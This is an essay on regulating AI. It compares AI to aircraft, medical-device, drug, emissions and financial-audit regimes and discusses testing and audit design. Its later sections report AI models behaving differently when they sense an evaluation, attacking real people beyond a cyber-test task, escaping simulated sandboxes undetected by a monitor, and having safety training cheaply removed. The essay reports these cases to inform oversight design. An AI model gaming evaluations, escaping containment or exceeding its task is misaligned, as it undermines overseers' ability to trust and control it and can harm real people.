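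Boeing's early safety assessment assumed that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. The company later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA test pilots and flight-test staff knew about the change, but the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that key certification engineers did not, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots needed. A House committee reported in 2020 that many of the Boeing employees who did the FAA's checking had felt under pressure. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure".

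False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Between the crashes, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft fly until three days after the second crash, by which time China and the EU had grounded it. The American grounding lasted 20 months.

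Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer proposes for this work, and supervisors who pressure those employees face penalties. Manufacturers must tell the agency about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must review the assumptions about pilot behaviour behind a new critical feature before it delegates decisions about that feature. Congress kept delegation because the agency still could not do all the work alone.

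An AI regulator would probably rely even more heavily on developers' staff, since they know the models best. It could also repeat the confusion over MCAS if a developer made a model more powerful after the safety assessment and told only some of the officials.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) got its breast implants certified and then filled most of them with a cheaper industrial silicone. About 300,000 women around the world received PIP implants. The notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland announced every visit in advance and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived.

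French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported that the implants ruptured unusually often, and took the implants off the market. A British government review put the risk of rupture at about twice that of other brands. PIP's founder received a four-year prison sentence for fraud in 2013. The FDA had inspected the factory in 2000, because PIP also made saline implants, and had sent the company a warning letter about its manufacturing, but TÜV Rheinland's certification continued for another decade.

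EU lawmakers tightened the system in a regulation that took effect in 2021. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. National and Commission experts jointly assess the notified bodies. These checks would have made PIP's fraud much harder, but they also left too few qualified bodies for all the devices that needed new certificates. In 2023 the EU had to extend the deadline for existing devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. A law that suddenly required outside certification for AI could create a similar backlog.

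### Who assesses an AI system in the EU

Under the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the law before it goes on sale. A developer of software that ranks job applicants will do this itself, without an outside assessor. It will check its quality system and technical documentation against the Act, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can later demand the documents and order the developer to correct, withdraw or recall the software, but like the American car regulator, they have to notice a problem first.

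| AI system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, critical infrastructure, migration, courts, and most policing uses | The developer |
| Biometric identification at a distance, biometric sorting by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition | The developer if it fully follows official EU standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Safety functions in medical devices, lifts and other products whose own EU law requires outside assessment | The notified body for that product |
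| Cars and aircraft | The authorities that already approve vehicles and aircraft |
| General-purpose models | Nobody; the Act has no conformity assessment for them |

Existing product law therefore gives some AI systems a stricter check than the AI Act would alone. Product law also provides a stricter check for some AI systems in the United States, where the FDA had authorised more than 800 medical devices containing AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models. But doctors at a hospital that uses an FDA-reviewed program to read scans can also ask a general chatbot about the same patient, even though no medical regulator has reviewed the chatbot.

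The AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. A developer does not have to repeat the assessment for changes it planned and documented in the original one, such as regular retraining on new data within set limits.

### Releasing a frontier model in the United States, the EU and China

No law in force in the United States or the EU requires government approval before a frontier model is released. In the EU, signatories to the Code of Practice normally send the Commission a report on a model's safety by the time they release it, but they don't have to wait for a reply. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model later. The three American state laws rely largely on transparency instead, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois requires a filing and a fee, but this is a form of registration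 and involves no judgement that the model is safe. Computer Weekly reports that the UK regulators for online services, data protection and equality can neither refuse nor pre-approve a new AI product.

Under the federal executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may choose to give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Just Security argued that the administration would have needed an existing statutory power or a new law to impose a permit system lawfully.

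Ten days after the order, the administration used an existing power, export controls, to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter had arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government had helped to test those safeguards before the launch.

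Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. But even if officials were right about the danger, no published standard specified how much resistance would have been enough. Anthropic called the order a recall and said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regained permission to offer Fable about two and a half weeks later, after working with the government on the model.

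OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through something closer to approval. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a limited preview on 26 June. About 20 companies took part, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model further, and the administration cleared it for wide release by 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

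The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. That seems right as a description of the pressure on the largest American developers, which have seen what can happen to a company that displeases the government. But the steps do not create a binding approval system like the one in drug law. A developer can release an unreviewed model without breaking any federal licensing rule, and it has no right to a decision if officials keep it waiting.

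China comes closer to formal approval. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people has had to complete a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. The company tests its model, the provincial internet regulator reviews the results and tries the model itself, and the national regulator publishes a list of services that have passed, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024. Although the rules require a filing, not a licence, a company cannot safely launch such a service without passing this review.

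The Chinese review focuses mostly on what a service tells the public. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and says a model should decline at least 95% of the test questions meant to be refused. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so they would not stop a laboratory from using a dangerous model in its own research.

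### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly, and Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that one of the main reasons is the difficulty of defining the product. A trial of a blood-pressure drug has a defined group of patients and a result that doctors can measure, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. The same model may write a school's timetable and search a bank's software for weaknesses, and customers will find uses that its developer never tried.

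This is a serious problem for the most demanding proposals. Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) would make the developer of an advanced model prove its safety, security and "net public benefit" before release. Nobody knows how to add up the benefits of a general-purpose model in advance. An aircraft regulator has an easier job, because it asks the maker to show that each dangerous failure on a list is improbable enough, without asking whether the airliner will be good for society. An AI regulator could do something similar for cyberattacks or biological weapons, provided the tests measure the risk reasonably well.

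Frequent changes are easier to handle. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, but a developer may retrain a model, give it new tools or alter its safeguards within weeks of release. Requiring a new approval for every change would either block useful repairs or become a formality. American law partly solves this problem for medical software. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device, and can then make those changes without applying again. A frontier developer could similarly get advance permission for minor retraining and return to the regulator when tests showed a large rise in a dangerous ability.

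Approval before sale also doesn't cover how developers use their systems internally. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight, to help build the next ones. During that time, someone could steal a model, or it could get out of a test environment, as several did in 2026.

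Drug law is a useful model here because it requires permission before human trials as well as before sale. *Certified Safe* likewise proposes one approval before a very large AI training run and another before deployment. The first approval would have to be based on the developer's security and its plans for testing, because the model would not yet exist.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because customers reached it through the company's own service. Carmakers can rarely do anything like this. But a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the model, since anyone can copy the weights and run it on their own machines. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. Someone posted them online about a week later, and Meta could not get the copies back.

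Built-in safeguards do not solve this, because a person who has the weights can retrain the model. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish showed in 2023 that they could largely remove the safety training from Llama 2, a later Meta model with public weights, for less than $200. A recall order for such a model can stop the developer from distributing more copies and require large hosting companies to remove theirs, but it would have little effect on a criminal who had already downloaded one.

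A simple calculation shows how much this matters to the case for approval. Suppose that a review delays a model by *T* months and that each month costs society *B* in lost benefits. The model has a probability *p* of being dangerous, the review has a chance *c* of detecting it, and a dangerous model does harm *H* before anyone stops it. The review is worthwhile if

*p × c × H > B × T*

In an invented example, a review delays a model's release by two months, at a cost of $100 million a month. The model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and the review has a 50% chance of detecting the danger. If the developer hosts the model and can switch it off after $2 billion of harm, the review prevents an expected loss of only $20 million, far less than the $200 million cost of the delay. If the weights are public and the harm reaches $50 billion, the review prevents an expected loss of $500 million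 and is well worth the delay.

Hosting a model can also have irreversible effects. A company can close the account of someone who has used its model to design a weapon, but it cannot take back the design. Still, hosting a model and publishing its weights differ enough to justify a separate approval for publication. A developer could offer a model through its own service for several months, learn how people misuse it, and then publish the weights. This would delay access for researchers and small firms, many of which rely on open models so that they can inspect and adapt them, keep their data private and avoid depending on a large company. A national rule would also have little effect on weights published by a foreign laboratory unless other governments adopted similar rules.

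### The argument over licensing

Supporters of licensing want the developer to carry the burden of proof. Under a recall system, officials have to show that a model is dangerous, often with less information than the company has, and they may manage it only after an attack. The Future of Life Institute would therefore let independent auditors employed or accredited by the government prohibit a release if they found a serious unresolved risk. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, compared AI with medicines during the committee's inquiry, pointing out that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator.

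Opponents reply that patients also suffer when a good drug arrives late. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the American drug law of 1962 had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) similarly warns that the June restrictions on AI could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

Peltzman's figure needs context, because some of the drugs that no longer appeared after 1962 would presumably have been of little value. The same 1962 law led the FDA to review drugs already on the market, and by 1984 it had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective. Kierans and colleagues also argue that strict documentation and outside checks have helped innovation in aviation software by making liability more predictable. For AI, the delay depends heavily on what the regulator requires. The government's extra tests of GPT-5.6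 held up its wide release by about two weeks, a short delay compared with years of drug trials. A review thorough enough to find subtle dangers would probably take longer.

Licensing could also protect the largest companies, because they can pay for tests and lawyers, and they know the officials. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes how this was already happening under the voluntary federal framework, whose text the big developers had seen while open-source developers were largely left out. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework in September.

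Publishing the rules would remove that advantage. The Future of Life Institute also proposes lighter requirements for less capable models, reasoning that small firms cannot afford to train the most powerful ones anyway. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug but can waive the fee for a small company's first application. These measures help a start-up with an ordinary model more than a small laboratory that has trained a very capable one cheaply, because the laboratory would need the full review and might have little revenue while it waited. The state could pay for the tests in such cases.

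Political abuse is harder to prevent through design. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any choke point will become a political tool for later administrations, and prefers the voluntary testing that CAISI already does. The treatment of Anthropic partly supports this warning. The company was in a legal fight with the Defense Department at the time, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether safety or hostility motivated the order. But officials acted without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one does not remove the danger. Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe models if the process is transparent and fair. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Fixed deadlines and written reasons would also help,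 because officials could otherwise punish a company by not answering.

Three bills now before Congress or in draft would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, with independent organisations doing the testing.
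- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with support from both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act deals best with a gap in ordinary product approval, which doesn't cover a developer's internal use of its models. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, while the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately. Until the other measures took effect, American developers would face the threat of a recall without safety standards like those a carmaker can check before it sells a car.

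## What a required test can and cannot show

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but they have to know that the vehicles would pass the government's crash tests. Federal standards specify the speed, the barrier and the dummies, so a company can't choose an easier test. AI law has few tests this specific. The EU's AI Act calls for evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", and the three American states largely leave the choice of test to the developer. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

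### From a named harm to a pass mark

Suppose a law requires developers to test whether a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. A company that controls every stage of the test can make its model unlikely to fail without falsifying anything.

The law should first specify the harm and the kind of person who might cause it. A "serious cyberattack" could mean shutting down a hospital or stealing one password, and a model that adds little to an expert's skills may help a novice a great deal.

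Testers then need measurable tasks that stand for the harm, such as breaking into a simulated company network. The choice of tasks can change the result. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026 METR revised its collection of tasks and the software that runs them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. METR had good reasons for the revision, since some of the old tasks were confusing or had scoring errors, but a developer with the same freedom could look for tasks that suit its model. A public body should therefore choose the tasks and keep some secret so that nobody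 can train a model on the answers.

A model can also fail a task because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. On the same tasks, GPT-4o had a time horizon of 9.2 minutes with METR's old software and 6.0 minutes with the new. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the law should require testers to try at least as hard as a well-funded attacker would, with current tools and many attempts, and to record how much time and money they spent. The EU's Code of Practice already has a similar provision for its signatories.

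The pass mark must be set before anyone sees the results, and the law must specify how to treat uncertainty. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Under a legal limit of eight hours, the model would pass on the central estimate but fail on the upper end of the interval. A cautious law would use the upper end. That would also give developers a reason to pay for more thorough tests, because more data usually narrows the interval. After METR doubled its number of long tasks, the upper end for Opus 4.5 fell to about 12 hours.

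Failing the test must have a consequence that the developer cannot negotiate afterwards. The law might require stronger safeguards and a second test, restrict the model to vetted customers, or forbid its release. It should also list the changes that require a new test, such as further training, new tools or weaker safeguards. Otherwise, a developer could pass the test and then sell a riskier version of the model.

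### What a clean result proves

Many safety tests look for failures that should be rare, such as a chatbot giving a suicidal teenager advice on methods. Suppose that the chatbot fails with probability *p* in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* test conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

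*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If people use the chatbot ten million times a day, that could mean up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, but the developer would need three million trials without a failure to lower that upper limit to ten a day.

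The developer must also report every attempt. A chatbot that really fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If the developer can run the whole test 20 times and submit the best result, the chance of at least one run without a failure rises to 64%.

Making trials independent is harder than it sounds. A tester might write 30 questions and reword each of them 100 times. If the chatbot responds the same way to every version of a question, the 3,000 trials amount to only about 30 independent ones, and the bound is close to 10%.

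The formula also assumes that the test cases resemble real use. Suppose the tests consist of short conversations in English, which make up 90% of use, and the chatbot never fails in these. In the other 10%, which are long or in other languages, it fails 2% of the time. With ten million uses a day, that means 20,000 failures a day, twice the supposed maximum. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that testing before deployment cannot fully predict how a system will behave in complex social and technical settings. A law can reduce the problem by requiring developers to draw test cases from records of actual use once these exist.

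An average failure rate is the wrong measure of how well an AI system resists attacks. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon will choose prompts deliberately and may need only one that works.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently during the test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, reports that in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

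This greatly weakens any pass mark that depends on good behaviour. In the worst case, the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and only the remaining 4% of trials show how it ordinarily behaves. A run of 3,000 trials without a failure would then contain 120 useful ones. The upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%, and the developer would need 75,000 trials without a failure to bring it back to 0.1%.

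The real effect may be much smaller, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it normally would. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity review transcripts of automated tests, and a judge model scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little indication of how the choices changed or by how much, as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post. A law could require developers to run matched cases with and without signs of a test, and to report the difference in failure rates. If the difference is large, the pass mark should apply to the cases that look real.

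Bad behaviour in a test is still strong evidence. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, the institute simulated the situation to study its behaviour. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. A developer should not be able to overturn a failed test by arguing that the model knew that nothing was at stake.

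Car regulators have already dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both models had passed the official laboratory test. The following year, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emissions controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

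From September 2017, the EU required new types of car to pass a road test as well as the laboratory one. The car drives for 90 to 120 minutes in normal traffic, through towns and countryside and on motorways. At first it could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, because road conditions vary and portable instruments are less precise. Even with this looser limit, the road test was harder to cheat, because the car had no unusual conditions to detect.

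The closest equivalent for AI would be to inspect a sample of a model's real work, or to replay real tasks that the model cannot easily distinguish from live ones. This will be less conclusive than a road test, because a diesel engine emits nitrogen oxides on every journey, whereas a model may do something dangerous once in a million tasks. Banning deliberate cheating would also achieve less for AI than for cars. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to deceive regulators, and some went to prison, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it.

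### Tests of capability, safeguards and discrimination

A test of dangerous capability measures what a model could do in the wrong hands, so testers normally switch its safeguards off. In the AISI evaluation that went wrong, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI gave it the internet access a real attacker would have. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A smaller test could easily have missed a rarer problem. Even if none of the 43 runs had shown this behaviour, its true rate could still have been about 7%.

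AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening controls on internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing the design of its tests. A law that requires rigorous testing should therefore also require secure test environments. However, a model tested with less internet access may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it.

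Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections resist attack. The UK government reported in December 2025 that AISI's testers took several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Since skilled testers nearly always succeed eventually, a sensible pass mark would specify how many hours or how much money an attack must take.

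AISI has since tested a different kind of safeguard, a monitor that watches what a model does without reading its reasoning. The testers asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. But the model refused to try in 64% of all runs. If refusals count as successes for the safeguards, the failure rate is about 16%. The law needs to specify which figure counts. The 45% seems the better guide to the monitor itself, because someone may find a way to stop the model refusing.

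Discrimination tests compare how a system treats different groups, so ordinary cases matter more than extreme ones. A 2021 New York City law has required annual bias audits of certain hiring tools since 2023. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no pass mark. An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3, though it could still be sued under ordinary discrimination law. The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would miss a tool that rejects older or disabled applicants. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, writes in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law appears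 too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do.

Even a well-designed audit of a hiring tool can miss what happens once people use it. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, they picked white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time. Requiring a human to make the final decision may therefore correct little of a tool's bias, and a regulator would need to examine the employer's actual decisions to find out.

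### When a result expires

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) points out that even a flawless evaluation before deployment assesses a system at only one point in time. Users may later discover better ways to prompt the model, even if the developer changes nothing. This can make the model more dangerous than its test suggested.

The time horizon of leading models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, doubles about every 3.6 months, according to METR's latest figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so a developer that tested only once a year could be selling a model able to complete tasks ten times as long as the model in its last report could.

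A regulator could use this trend to set an expiry date. Suppose that the law requires stricter safeguards once a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours, and that a developer's current model scores 10 hours. If its later versions follow the trend, they will reach the limit after

*3.6 × log₂(40 ÷ 10) = 7.2 months*

This depends on an accurate starting score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift a model's score by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true figure in the example were 23 hours, the developer would reach the limit in less than three months. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore a more reliable basis for deciding how often to test than a single score is for deciding who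 passes.

Doublings of an AI's time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, difficulty rises more steadily, so the trend is more meaningful for today's leading models. The trend still covers mostly software work, so a law on biological weapons would need its own estimate.

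Tests also become less informative as models improve. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after a model that scored about five hours, and Cotra (2026) already considered her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to separate the best models. A statute that names a particular test should let the regulator replace it without waiting for the legislature.

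Publication adds delay. METR (2026) finished its observations on a version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, but they appeared only on 9 November, after METR had completed a newer assessment based on much more internal information. On METR's trend, the leading time horizon would have grown by about a third in those 47 days. It seems reasonable for frontier developers' test results to expire after three or four months, or at the next substantial change if that comes sooner.

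### Where a score is enough

A high score on a dangerous-capability test can justify stricter duties by itself, because it shows that the model can do the task. A low score is weaker evidence that the model can't, since the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have held back. The law can therefore impose duties after a high score more readily than it lifts them after a low one.

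| Duty | What a test can establish | What evidence of practice should add |
|---|---|---|
| Apply stricter controls above a capability limit | That the model has reached the limit | For models below it, signs of greater ability in real use |
| Keep a tool with one fixed task accurate | Its error rate on representative cases | Records that customers use it for that task |
| Maintain effective safeguards | How much effort skilled testers needed to defeat them | Actual attacks and how quickly the developer responded |
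| Avoid discrimination in decisions about people | How the tool's results differ between groups | The final decisions, including those where staff overruled the tool |
| Keep catastrophic risk low | Some dangerous abilities and weaknesses | Security, internal use, near misses and incidents |

A test score comes closest to establishing a tool's accuracy when the tool has one fixed task, such as reading a particular kind of scan, because the test scans can resemble those of real patients and a doctor can often determine the right answer. But no feasible number of trials could show that a model has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe each time someone uses it.

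Evidence of practice also requires preparation. If a company knows of 40 harmful errors but not how many times people used the system, nobody can calculate a failure rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that a company may be unable to recover such information later if it didn't collect it from the start. A law should therefore require developers and deployers to decide before release which uses and failures they will count, and to keep the totals in a form outsiders can check.

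## Who audits, who pays and what gets published

Records of use and failure help outsiders only if someone independent can examine them. An auditor with access to non-public information checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. In Illinois, annual audits of large frontier developers begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would extend outside audits nationwide. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, and its sponsors revised it in November.

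An audit law must specify what the auditor examines and against what standard, who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, what gets published, and what happens if the auditor is wrong.

### Scope and standard

Under the text that the Illinois General Assembly enacted, the auditor checks compliance with only one section of the Act, although Skadden describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general. That section requires developers to follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer that had failed to report an accident, unless the failure also violated the developer's own framework.

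The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Since the developer writes the framework and picks its own danger thresholds, the auditor mostly checks whether it kept its own promises. The auditor has more discretion when assessing internal controls, because that assessment must cover whether the developer has given senior staff real authority. An auditor could report, for example, that the head of safety has no power to delay a release.

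In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a much wider scope. Auditors would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would also compare a company with regulations and the industry's best practice, so they could criticise a lenient threshold. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but the argument for a standard the company doesn't write is still sound.

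Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from financial auditing, where detailed rules cover how accountants take samples and confirm bank balances. NetChoice (2026), a trade association that opposed the bill, told legislators that no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models. This is largely true, although accountants do have an international standard, ISAE 3000, for checking non-financial claims such as a company's carbon emissions. It could guide an AI auditor in gathering and documenting evidence, but it does not specify how much evidence would show that a model cannot help build a weapon. The revised FRONTIER Act would not fill this gap, since it sets no binding federal safety standards.

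### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. But no public body approves auditors, and a developer can keep the same one indefinitely.

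These rules prevent a bribe in the form of a success fee. They do little about an auditor's hope of winning next year's contract. Suppose that an honest but damaging report raises the chance of losing the client by *r*, and that keeping the client is worth *V* in future profit. A falsely clean report has a probability *d* of coming to light, and would then cost the auditor *L* in penalties and lost business. An auditor who cared only about money would report honestly if

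*d × L > r × V*

As an invented example, suppose *r* is 40%, *V* is $5 million and *d* is 5%. Honesty is then more profitable only if exposure would cost the auditor more than $40 million. Most auditors also care about being honest, but a legislature shouldn't rely on that when it can change their financial incentives.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 of these plants. About half kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

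Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) found that the new arrangements made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. This matters because honest reports make people safer only if companies respond to them.

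The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements. Repeat measurements would also be harder to copy for AI. They work for a chimney because an engineer can go back and compare two numbers, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a laboratory's safety controls are adequate. A second team could still repeat a sample of an AI auditor's tests, or check whether documents support the conclusions.

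The United States improved its supervision of financial auditing after the Enron scandal but left the client paying the auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to audit clients and gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor. The lead partner on an audit now has to change at least every five years.

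The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee. Its inspections seem to have improved audits. Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect auditors on their territory, so Phillip Lamoreaux was able to compare auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not in a 2016 study. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls.

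PCAOB inspectors still found in 2023 that 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, although they had deliberately picked many risky audits. Audit firms can also compromise inspections. KPMG, one of the largest, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

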